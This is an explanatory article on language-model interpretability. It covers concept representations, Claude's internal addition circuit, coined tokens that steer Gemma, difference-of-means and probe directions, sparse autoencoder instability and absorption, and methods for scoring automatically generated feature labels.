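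On this measure, the models' groupings scored better than the human categories for every number of groups that Shani and colleagues tried. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep untidier categories that suit flexible reasoning. But the models' groupings were likely to score better, because k-means works by reducing the same squared distances that the formula penalises, and people did not develop categories like "furniture" to form tight clusters in a model's embedding space. The scores had no clear relation to how well the models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so better compression does not seem to make a model more capable.

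Some features respond to typical examples of a human concept, but also to things people would not usually group with them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. "Transit infrastructure" is a reasonable name for it, though the term doesn't normally cover wormholes. Another study found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to lines of code that draw eyes.

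### Two ways to add, two ways to be yellow

A model can also use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar procedure. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the sum. Another works out that the sum ends in 5, because 6 plus 9 does. If the rough estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

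When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The model was trained on many explanations of addition, and its account resembles those. But it had to learn how to do the calculation by learning to predict the right number, and nothing in training required its account to match the method it used.

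The model's two paths for addition, one producing "roughly 90" and the other "ends in 5", both use concepts people understand, and a shopper might use either to check a bill. But the model runs both paths at once, which is unusual. Beckmann and Queloz consider this a general difference from human thinking. In their view, models develop compact rules that deserve to be called understanding, but also keep memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb, and may use all of them on the same task. A researcher who finds one mechanism for addition may therefore have found only part of how the model adds.

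Another Anthropic experiment suggests that models may separate things that people keep together. Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another for the fact that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* instead describes a split between correct and incorrect statements, such as "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red". On either account, the model doesn't check both claims against a single picture of the world.

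For a person, believing that bananas are yellow is the same as believing it's true that bananas are yellow. If a model can have one belief without the other, it can contradict itself even when all its parts work correctly. There may then be no single answer to whether the model believes that bananas are yellow. A probe trained on statements labelled true and false could also read the mechanism behind one belief while the model's behaviour depends on the mechanism behind the other.

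### Can grandmasters learn from a chess program?

The overlap between language models and people is not very surprising, because the models learn from text that people wrote. But AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Some concepts seem useful enough that any good player will arrive at them.

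Stronger play may also lead away from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers do so with only 50 to 65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien, but more ordinary explanations are possible. The deeper layers may still represent control of the centre in a format that the test missed, or they may have dropped it once earlier layers had used it to narrow down the possible moves.

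A better way to show that a program has its own concepts is to find one and teach it to a person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four chess grandmasters, all of whom had held a world title of some kind. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, and kept only those that were new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples.

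The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally they tried new positions built around the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first ones. Because they learned from examples, they could pick up a concept without having a name for it, much as children learn what counts as a dog.

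Four players are a small sample, and a higher score doesn't prove that they grasped the idea in the form in which AlphaZero represents it. The players were also unusually well prepared. Hewitt and colleagues borrow a notion from educational psychology, that people can learn what lies just beyond their present understanding, and world champions' understanding of chess is closer to AlphaZero's than anyone else's. Chess answers can also be checked, because AlphaZero is the stronger player and its move can be treated as correct. Researchers usually have no such check for an unfamiliar feature in a language model, and they may have no way to tell a deep idea from a quirk of the training data.

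### Asking for a "lack" answer

If models have concepts that people lack, one response is to coin words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words succeed when they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They also argue that new words help researchers remember that a model's category may not match a human one. For example, a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron", although the model's category probably differs from sentiment in ways that nobody has yet studied.

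They also propose a way to give a language model such a word. The researcher adds one token to the vocabulary and puts it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts only the new token's embedding until the prompt produces the desired kind of response. Since no other parameters change, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Most of these words carry a human concept to the model, but one was meant to carry a concept from the model to people. Hewitt and colleagues had an early Gemma model score its own answers, and trained a word for whatever made it score them highly. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to help and warned about hazardous ingredients. It gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and the second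 kind 3.2. So Gemma seems to score enthusiastic answers higher than refusals, which is useful to know and which people can understand.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain the new words. Gemma-3-4B could often do this without having been trained to. For example, it said of a word for deliberately wrong answers, "They're like a digital shrug". To check such explanations, the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, or with a one-word synonym the model suggested, and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same.

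The percentages below show how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each prompt reproduced. For example, Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so 98 percent means Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences.

| Behaviour | New word | Model's description of it | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
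| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most of these behaviours, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the new word. The exception was the habit of saying "like". Gemma adopted it fully when given the new word but could not describe it well enough to reproduce it, so a model may be able to use a concept without being able to describe it.

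The oddest result came from an informal experiment with the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity because people don't use it that way. But the two models are related, since Google builds Gemma on Gemini research and technology. A person might also give a short answer to such a strange request, and it would help to test this by asking some people.

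Critics of the proposal might say that existing words are enough, because any concept can be described at sufficient length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions are clumsy to combine, whereas someone who has the word "house" can make "houseboat" and "courthouse". The follow-up gives the critics some support, since ordinary English descriptions reproduced 83 percent of the effect on average. But the behaviours in that test, such as brevity and flattery, were already human concepts. A harder test would be to train a word for a feature that no researcher can name and see whether people learn to use the word correctly.

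### Half of "royal"

When we coin a word for a feature, we assume that the feature has a meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether a word has its meaning by itself, as atomists such as Jerry Fodor held, or only through its relations to other words, as holists hold. For a holist, the meaning of "dog" consists of relations such as being closer to "wolf" than to "chair". Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that language models fit holism better than atomism.

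Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two words might be close in one space and far apart in another, so the holist must explain which space is right. Grindrod answers by comparing words' neighbours instead of their positions. On this view, two models represent "dog" alike to the extent that the same words surround it in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. The comparison still works when someone rotates a model's coordinates, because every word keeps its neighbours even though every number changes.

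Sparse autoencoders seem to offer an alternative. If they can rewrite an activation as a sum of features, perhaps "king" means a mixture of masculine, royal and leader, whatever its neighbours are. Grindrod doubts that rebuilding an activation from parts shows that the parts have meanings. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable. The same strips could help rebuild many words, but no one could learn from them what the words mean.

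The features that researchers find don't look much like basic ingredients. In a small model, four features account for most of the activation at "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. A feature for the word "grow" itself is by far the strongest, so the others contribute little. A random sample of features from Gemma 2 includes ones for roofing materials, sports injuries and the word "namespace" in computer code. A feature's strength can also be any number, but it is unclear what a "royal" feature at half strength would mean for the concept of a king.

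Grindrod concludes that features are more like extra words than like the ingredients of words, and that they get their meaning from their neighbours, as words do. But there is always another direction between any two directions, and we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. Anyone who holds this holist view therefore needs to explain why only some directions are meaningful.

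The dispute affects how far to trust a list of labelled features. If a dictionary has only one feature for blue, that feature will also cover navy and turquoise. If a larger dictionary adds features for those shades, the original feature may cover less, even if it is still labelled "blue". An atomist can treat each entry as a separate discovery, while a holist would check what else is in the dictionary before trusting the label.

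Beckmann and Queloz use a more practical standard. They count a feature as representing the Golden Gate Bridge if it responds to the bridge under many descriptions, responds most strongly only to the bridge, and causes the model to talk about it. Researchers can test each feature separately, but the result still depends on the rest of the network, which turns the feature's vector into words. The same vector would do something else in a model with different weights, as the experiments on wolves and number lists showed. This rules out a meaning that belongs to the vector alone, but it does not show that every feature depends on every other.

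Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability rests on reification, the mistake of treating abstractions and statistical artifacts as concrete things. This criticism fits a direction that someone has only found and named, but it is harder to apply to one that changes the model's behaviour predictably, as the Golden Gate Bridge direction did.

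## How do researchers find the direction for a concept?

Researchers can look for a pet-ness direction with supervised or unsupervised methods. In a supervised method, they collect examples of pets and of other animals, label them, and compare the model's activations on the two groups. In an unsupervised method, they train a second network to find directions that recur in the activations, then work out what those directions represent. This can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but researchers have much less control over what they get.

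### A direction from four animals

The simplest supervised method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, average the activations within each group, and subtract:

w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Suppose the activations for four animals have only two coordinates, and we happen to know what each one measures.

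| | pet-ness | size | score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| tiger | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| bear | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.52 |

The pets average (0.9, 0.3) and the wild animals (0.1, 0.9), so subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). Each animal's score is its dot product with that direction. A cut-off of 0.04, halfway between the two groups' average scores, sorts all four animals correctly.

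But this direction measures smallness as well as pet-ness, because both wild animals are bigger than both pets. A field mouse at (0.1, 0.02) scores 0.07 and counts as a pet, while a horse at (0.7, 1.0) scores −0.04 and doesn't. Size is a confound, a property that differs between the groups but isn't the one the researcher is studying. Replacing the tiger and the bear with a wolf at (0.1, 0.5) and a stoat at (0.1, 0.1) makes the wild animals the same size as the pets on average. The difference is then (0.8, 0), which measures only pet-ness.

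The problem is easy to fix here because the columns have labels. A real model has thousands of unlabelled coordinates, so the researcher has to guess what else might differ between the two sets of texts, such as length, topic or style.

The other common supervised method is the linear probe, which learns its direction by trial and error. It computes

P(pet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. A probe is just as vulnerable to confounds. With the original four animals, it could get every answer right by looking only at size.

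*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 500 concepts, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The paper measured how often a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and both methods got about 0.94. But a classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, got 0.914, so most of the concepts were evidently easy to spot from the wording.

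Authorship was also a less obvious confound in the training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, so a direction fitted to them might partly track which model wrote a text. The test set limited how much tracking authorship could help, because it included texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

Even with perfect examples, supervised methods find only the concepts researchers look for. A dataset of pets won't show them that the model also tracks, say, whether an animal is the hero of the story. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to find properties of a model that nobody has thought of.

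### Starting without a concept

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known unsupervised method. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation h from the language model, turns it into a long list of feature strengths z, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature, so the decoder adds up a few directions, each multiplied by its strength. The language model itself stays frozen while training adjusts the SAE's parameters to lower the loss

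L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that makes the SAE use few features at a time. S(z) is either the number of active features or the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Many recent SAEs use a design called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Typical dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, of which a few dozen might be active on any one token.

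*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The SAE's loss, like the next-token loss, doesn't measure whether a feature matches a human concept. Researchers hope that the shortest description of an activation will also be meaningful.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input rather than to rebuild its own input. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation, which makes them useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. Anthropic used a version that spans several layers to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

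### The pet feature that ignores cats

A short description isn't always the one a person would choose. Suppose a model represents pets with the direction (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes cats from other pets with (0, 1). Its activation is then (1, 0) for a hamster, leaving out whatever is special about hamsters, and (1, 1) for a cat. Two dictionaries can both rebuild these activations perfectly:

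| Dictionary | Features active on "cat" | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
| "pet" (1, 0) and "cat" (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| "pet" (1, 0) and "cat" (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the cat feature already includes pet-ness, so the pet feature does not activate on cats. Every cat in this example is a pet, so combining the two loses no information, and it reduces the SAE's penalty on each cat. The encoder can keep the pet feature at zero on cats by taking the dot product of the input with (1, −1), which gives 1 for a hamster and 0 for a cat.

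This is called feature absorption. A researcher who saw the pet feature respond to hamsters, dogs and goldfish would call it "pets", and when it did not activate on a text about a cat, would conclude that the text had nothing to do with pets. Ablating the feature would not remove the information that the cat is a pet. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a real example, in which a feature for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion", which has its own feature.

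A related problem, feature splitting, appears when researchers train larger dictionaries. A single pet feature in a small dictionary may be replaced in a larger one by separate features for cats, dogs and hamsters, each of which also partly encodes "pet". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tracked this for words beginning with "a" in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature detected 88 to 100 percent of the words in each group they checked, such as those beginning with "ab" or "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the feature for "a" detected only 24 percent of the "ab" words and 34 percent of the "ap" words, which now had their own features.

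The general feature for "a" came back in the largest dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. This contradicts the usual view of splitting, in which features keep getting narrower as the dictionary grows. The drop in the middle also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones did, 128 instead of 32. This fits the cat example, because combining cat with pet saves one active feature, and that saving matters less when the SAE can use more of them.

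### Same data, different features

If SAEs find the model's real features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting values. Since an SAE's features come in an arbitrary order, they used an algorithm to find the best overall pairing between the features of two SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

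By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features could still be interpreted. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could tell which texts activated the feature with about 87 percent accuracy. Yet the cosine similarity between this feature and its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. So a feature can be easy to interpret and still be missing from another SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations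 rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

How many features SAEs share depends on their type. Older designs that penalise the sum of the feature strengths are more stable than TopK. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that small SAEs of this older kind shared more than 90 percent of their features. Longer training also increases the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another SAE. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The higher average doesn't contradict the 42 percent, because they required only the decoder vectors to match and their dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia.

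Removing the stable features made the SAE's reconstructions and the language model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features made little difference. The unstable features were also more superficial. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the stable ones.

However, the unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions differed, so they weren't just noise. In the invented table of animals, the same plane can be described by one pair of axes or by another pair turned by 45 degrees. Two SAEs may likewise learn different axes for the same plane.

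An SAE can also reach a low reconstruction error before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction quality close to the reference's, but only 2 percent of the features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

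Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the language model and everyone who studies it gets the same ones. This strengthens the case for going back to neurons, if they are as readable as the work from October and November 2026 suggests.

### Does a bigger dictionary have the same words?

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, which the model does not determine. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) examines whether any size gives a complete list of basic features. One test, called stitching, moves features from a large SAE into a small one. Some of them replace similar features that the small SAE already had, but others improve its reconstructions, so the small SAE was incomplete.

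A larger SAE might still give a complete list of features, but a second test suggests that the features in large SAEs aren't basic. Leask trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, treating each direction as an activation. Many of the directions were combinations of features found in a smaller SAE. The absorbed cat feature is a simple example of such a combination, since its direction, (0.71, 0.71), is the sum of a pet part and a cat part.

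Peng and colleagues defend the idea that there are basic, or "atomic", features to find. They assume the strong linear representation hypothesis and prove that an SAE with fewer features than the model should recover the model's most common features first, if it uses a suitable number of features at a time, and that larger SAEs should add rarer ones.

They explain the idea with a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and is allowed only a small vocabulary. The person could save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the vocabulary would be just as large and the descriptions would be longer. The ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk" are better.

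This argument works because trees and sidewalks can occur separately. The concept of a cat never occurs without the concept of a pet, so Peng and colleagues need a separate proof for such hierarchies, which guarantees less. A large enough SAE should have one feature that is active for all pets and another for cats, but the direction of the cat feature isn't fully determined.

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will also appear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match at all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. Principal components matched in at most 15 percent of cases, usually about 1 percent.

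Larger dictionaries also separated some concepts that smaller ones had combined in a single feature. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these.

These results can be partly reconciled with the findings on random seeds. If common features are stable and rare ones are not, the share of stable features will fall as a dictionary grows, even while their number rises. In the Llama dictionary, a 30 percent share is still about 39,000 features. The theory would have more trouble explaining concepts that aren't single directions, such as the weekdays, which lie on a circle, because it assumes that every concept is a single direction. Researchers also haven't tested it in this way on the middle layers of a chat model.

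### SAEs against simpler methods

A researcher with a particular concept in mind may care mainly about whether SAE features work better than a probe or a difference of means, and little about whether they are atomic. *AxBench* compared these methods on detecting concepts and on steering. In the steering test, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. A low rating on any of the three made the overall score low.

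| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than the difference of means on both tests, although the concepts came from a list of SAE features and their labels. In detection, most of the gap came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the feature, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This did not improve steering, and none of the methods in the table that add a direction steered nearly as well as asking the model to mention the concept. Wu and colleagues' new method, ReFT-r1, did much better by training one direction for detection and steering together.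 Its steering score averaged 0.57 on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.71 for prompting, but on the larger model it was only about half the score for prompting.

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but steers less than half as well, which is even clearer evidence that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. This is probably because the directions for reading and writing a concept can differ, as they can for elephants. Suppose one coordinate holds pet-ness plus formality, and another holds formality alone. A probe can read pet-ness perfectly with (1, −1), which subtracts the formality, but adding (1, −1) to an activation also makes the text less formal. If both groups of texts are equally formal, the difference of means gives (1, 0), and adding that changes only pet-ness.

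Another difficulty with SAE features is that their effects can depend on context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. In three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, few features had the same effect in every context. Some features seem to help with an operation such as copying. In one task, the model sees a string of random words, then the start of the same string again, and has to give the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this will favour "enlarged" in one prompt and another word in the next. Its function is clear, but researchers could not use it to steer the model towards a particular word or topic.

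Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they would rely on meaningful concepts, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. But it thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset.

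Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting. The concepts differed from those in *AxBench* and were probably simpler, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method requires labelled data, so it loses some of the advantage of being unsupervised. Still, the results show that at least some SAE features, when labelled well, have the effects their labels suggest.

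More worryingly, SAEs with frozen random encoders or decoders did about as well as fully trained ones at probing and at editing the model's behaviour in a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Hoang and colleagues. Heap (2026) applies the lesson of the dead salmon to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, arguing that high scores from automatic labelling don't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

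### Repairs and their limits

Several newer designs try to fix these problems. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to reduce absorption. Their dictionary has nested parts, each containing the smaller ones, and every part, including the whole dictionary, has to rebuild the activation by itself. If the smallest part has room for "pet" but not for "cat", its pet feature has to respond to cats as well, because no other feature in that part can represent that cats are pets. However, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three kinds of SAE in which Hoang and colleagues found that features rarely have one consistent effect.

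Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable. They pooled the features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE. After a little more training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, questions whether adding up features is enough, and argues that models also encode how features combine, since "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". Adding a component for such combinations cut an SAE's reconstruction error by 41 percent. But when Claflin measured how well the reconstruction preserved the language model's predictions, the linear part of the new component accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so the results are only weak evidence that the missing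 information is in the combinations.

Recent theory suggests that some of these problems are inherent to SAEs. Hoang and colleagues summarise a 2026 analysis by Cui and colleagues, which found that SAEs can't fully recover a model's true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Another analysis, by Mencattini and colleagues, found that forcing each feature to have a single meaning makes the reconstructions worse and requires more active features. In the cat example, keeping the pet feature to a single meaning requires one extra active feature every time. More data won't necessarily help either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that only one set of features fits the data best.

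The design of an SAE can also affect the angles between the directions it finds. Costa and Tolooshams show that if the encoder and decoder share the same vectors, all of length 1, and the encoder has no offset, training pushes the directions of features that are active together towards right angles, even if the model's own directions overlap. Separate encoder vectors and offsets make it easier for an SAE to keep that overlap, so two researchers using different designs on the same activations could disagree about whether "cat" and "pet" are related.

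## How can anyone tell what a feature represents?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds tens of thousands of unlabeled directions in a language model. That is too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers usually have a second language model write the labels and a third check them.

### A feature called "pets"

Suppose an SAE has learned feature 4,071. A researcher runs a few million words through the model, records how strongly the feature activates on each token, and keeps the passages with the highest activations. These passages mention puppies, kittens and rabbits. The researcher gives ten of them to a language model and asks what they have in common, and the model outputs the label "pets".

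The recipe goes back to 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. To find out whether such a label is any good, researchers give it to a second model, the judge, together with passages that the first model hasn't seen. In a detection test, the judge uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. In a simulation test, it predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

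r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are no better than chance.

Nobody has noticed that the top passages all come from advertisements for vets. The table uses one number per passage to keep the arithmetic short.

| Passage | Real activation | Predicted from "pets" | Predicted from "veterinary advertisements" |
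|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for puppy vaccinations | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Advertisement for cats' dental checks | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Minutes of a budget meeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diary entry about a dog | 1 | 8 | 0 |

On the first three passages, both labels score 0.98 and would pass a detection test perfectly. Adding the diary entry lowers the score for "pets" to 0.64, while "veterinary advertisements" stays at 0.98. As with the Colorado neuron, a test that compares top passages with random ones could easily miss the mistake.

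In the original project, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score could reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns rather than a good description.

### What is a high score worth?

A judge might get a high score without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing, a common variant of detection. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The paper used data on 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Neuronpedia's software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activate the feature and 3.6 in passages that don't. A rule that only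 counted marks, and was given the number that inactive passages get, sorted the passages with 96.9 percent accuracy. Language models that had read the labels were 83.8 percent accurate.

The site also crops passages around the token with the highest activation, so that token is in the middle 91 percent of the time. Always predicting the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.73.

The judges don't seem to have relied on the number of marks. Neither of the two that Chen checked followed it, and removing that clue left one judge's scores about the same. But when counting the marks scores 97 percent without any label, a judge's score of 84 percent is very little evidence about the label. Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule next to every score, and repeating the test with labels swapped between features. On passages cropped at random places, one judge's predictions correlated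 at 0.33 with the real activations when it used the right labels and at 0.01 when it used swapped ones, so the labels did carry some information.

Scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. This share would be 1 if every feature kept its score and about 0 if the scores were pure noise. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

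| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of passages from one collection | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Drawing a different random set of passages from the same collection changed which features had the best simulation scores. The top ten in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. This may be partly because many features are about equally easy to label, so a little noise reorders them. Average scores were much more stable. On Pythia, for instance, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the type of SAE never explained more than 11 percent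 of the variation in scores, so when two papers report different scores for two designs, the difference may well come from how the tests were run.

Even an accurate label may not single out a feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. Someone who knew only a feature's label would, on average, still have about seven features to choose from. Some of this sharing is harmless, because the features come from two models and many layers, and several may do the same job. But the experts' notes suggest that other features with the same label do different jobs. For example, they describe one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra and another as active in several languages.

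McCann proposes a harder test. Given two similar features, the judge must use the label of one to tell the passages that activate only that feature from those that activate only the other. This needs about 32 times as many calls to the judge as giving each feature a single detection score.

### How the label goes wrong

A label may fit only the strongest activations. The veterinary feature might respond at half strength to notices about vaccinating cattle rather than pets, and more weakly to any advertisement asking people to book an appointment. The ten passages that activate the feature most strongly would reveal none of this, so newer procedures also sample weaker activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labelling model up to ten top passages plus five from each quarter of the feature's active range, and tests the label on passages that activate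 a similar feature but not this one. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge has to predict which band of activation each passage belongs to.

*From Input to Output* (2026) reverses the test by having a language model write new texts from the label. Some should activate the feature, and others are near misses that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the results for the two groups, which is low unless both results are high. With the label "pets", passages about pets would rarely activate the veterinary feature, while passages about wolves would rightly leave it inactive. If the results were 0.2 and 0.9, the label would score 0.33, although the ordinary average is 0.55.

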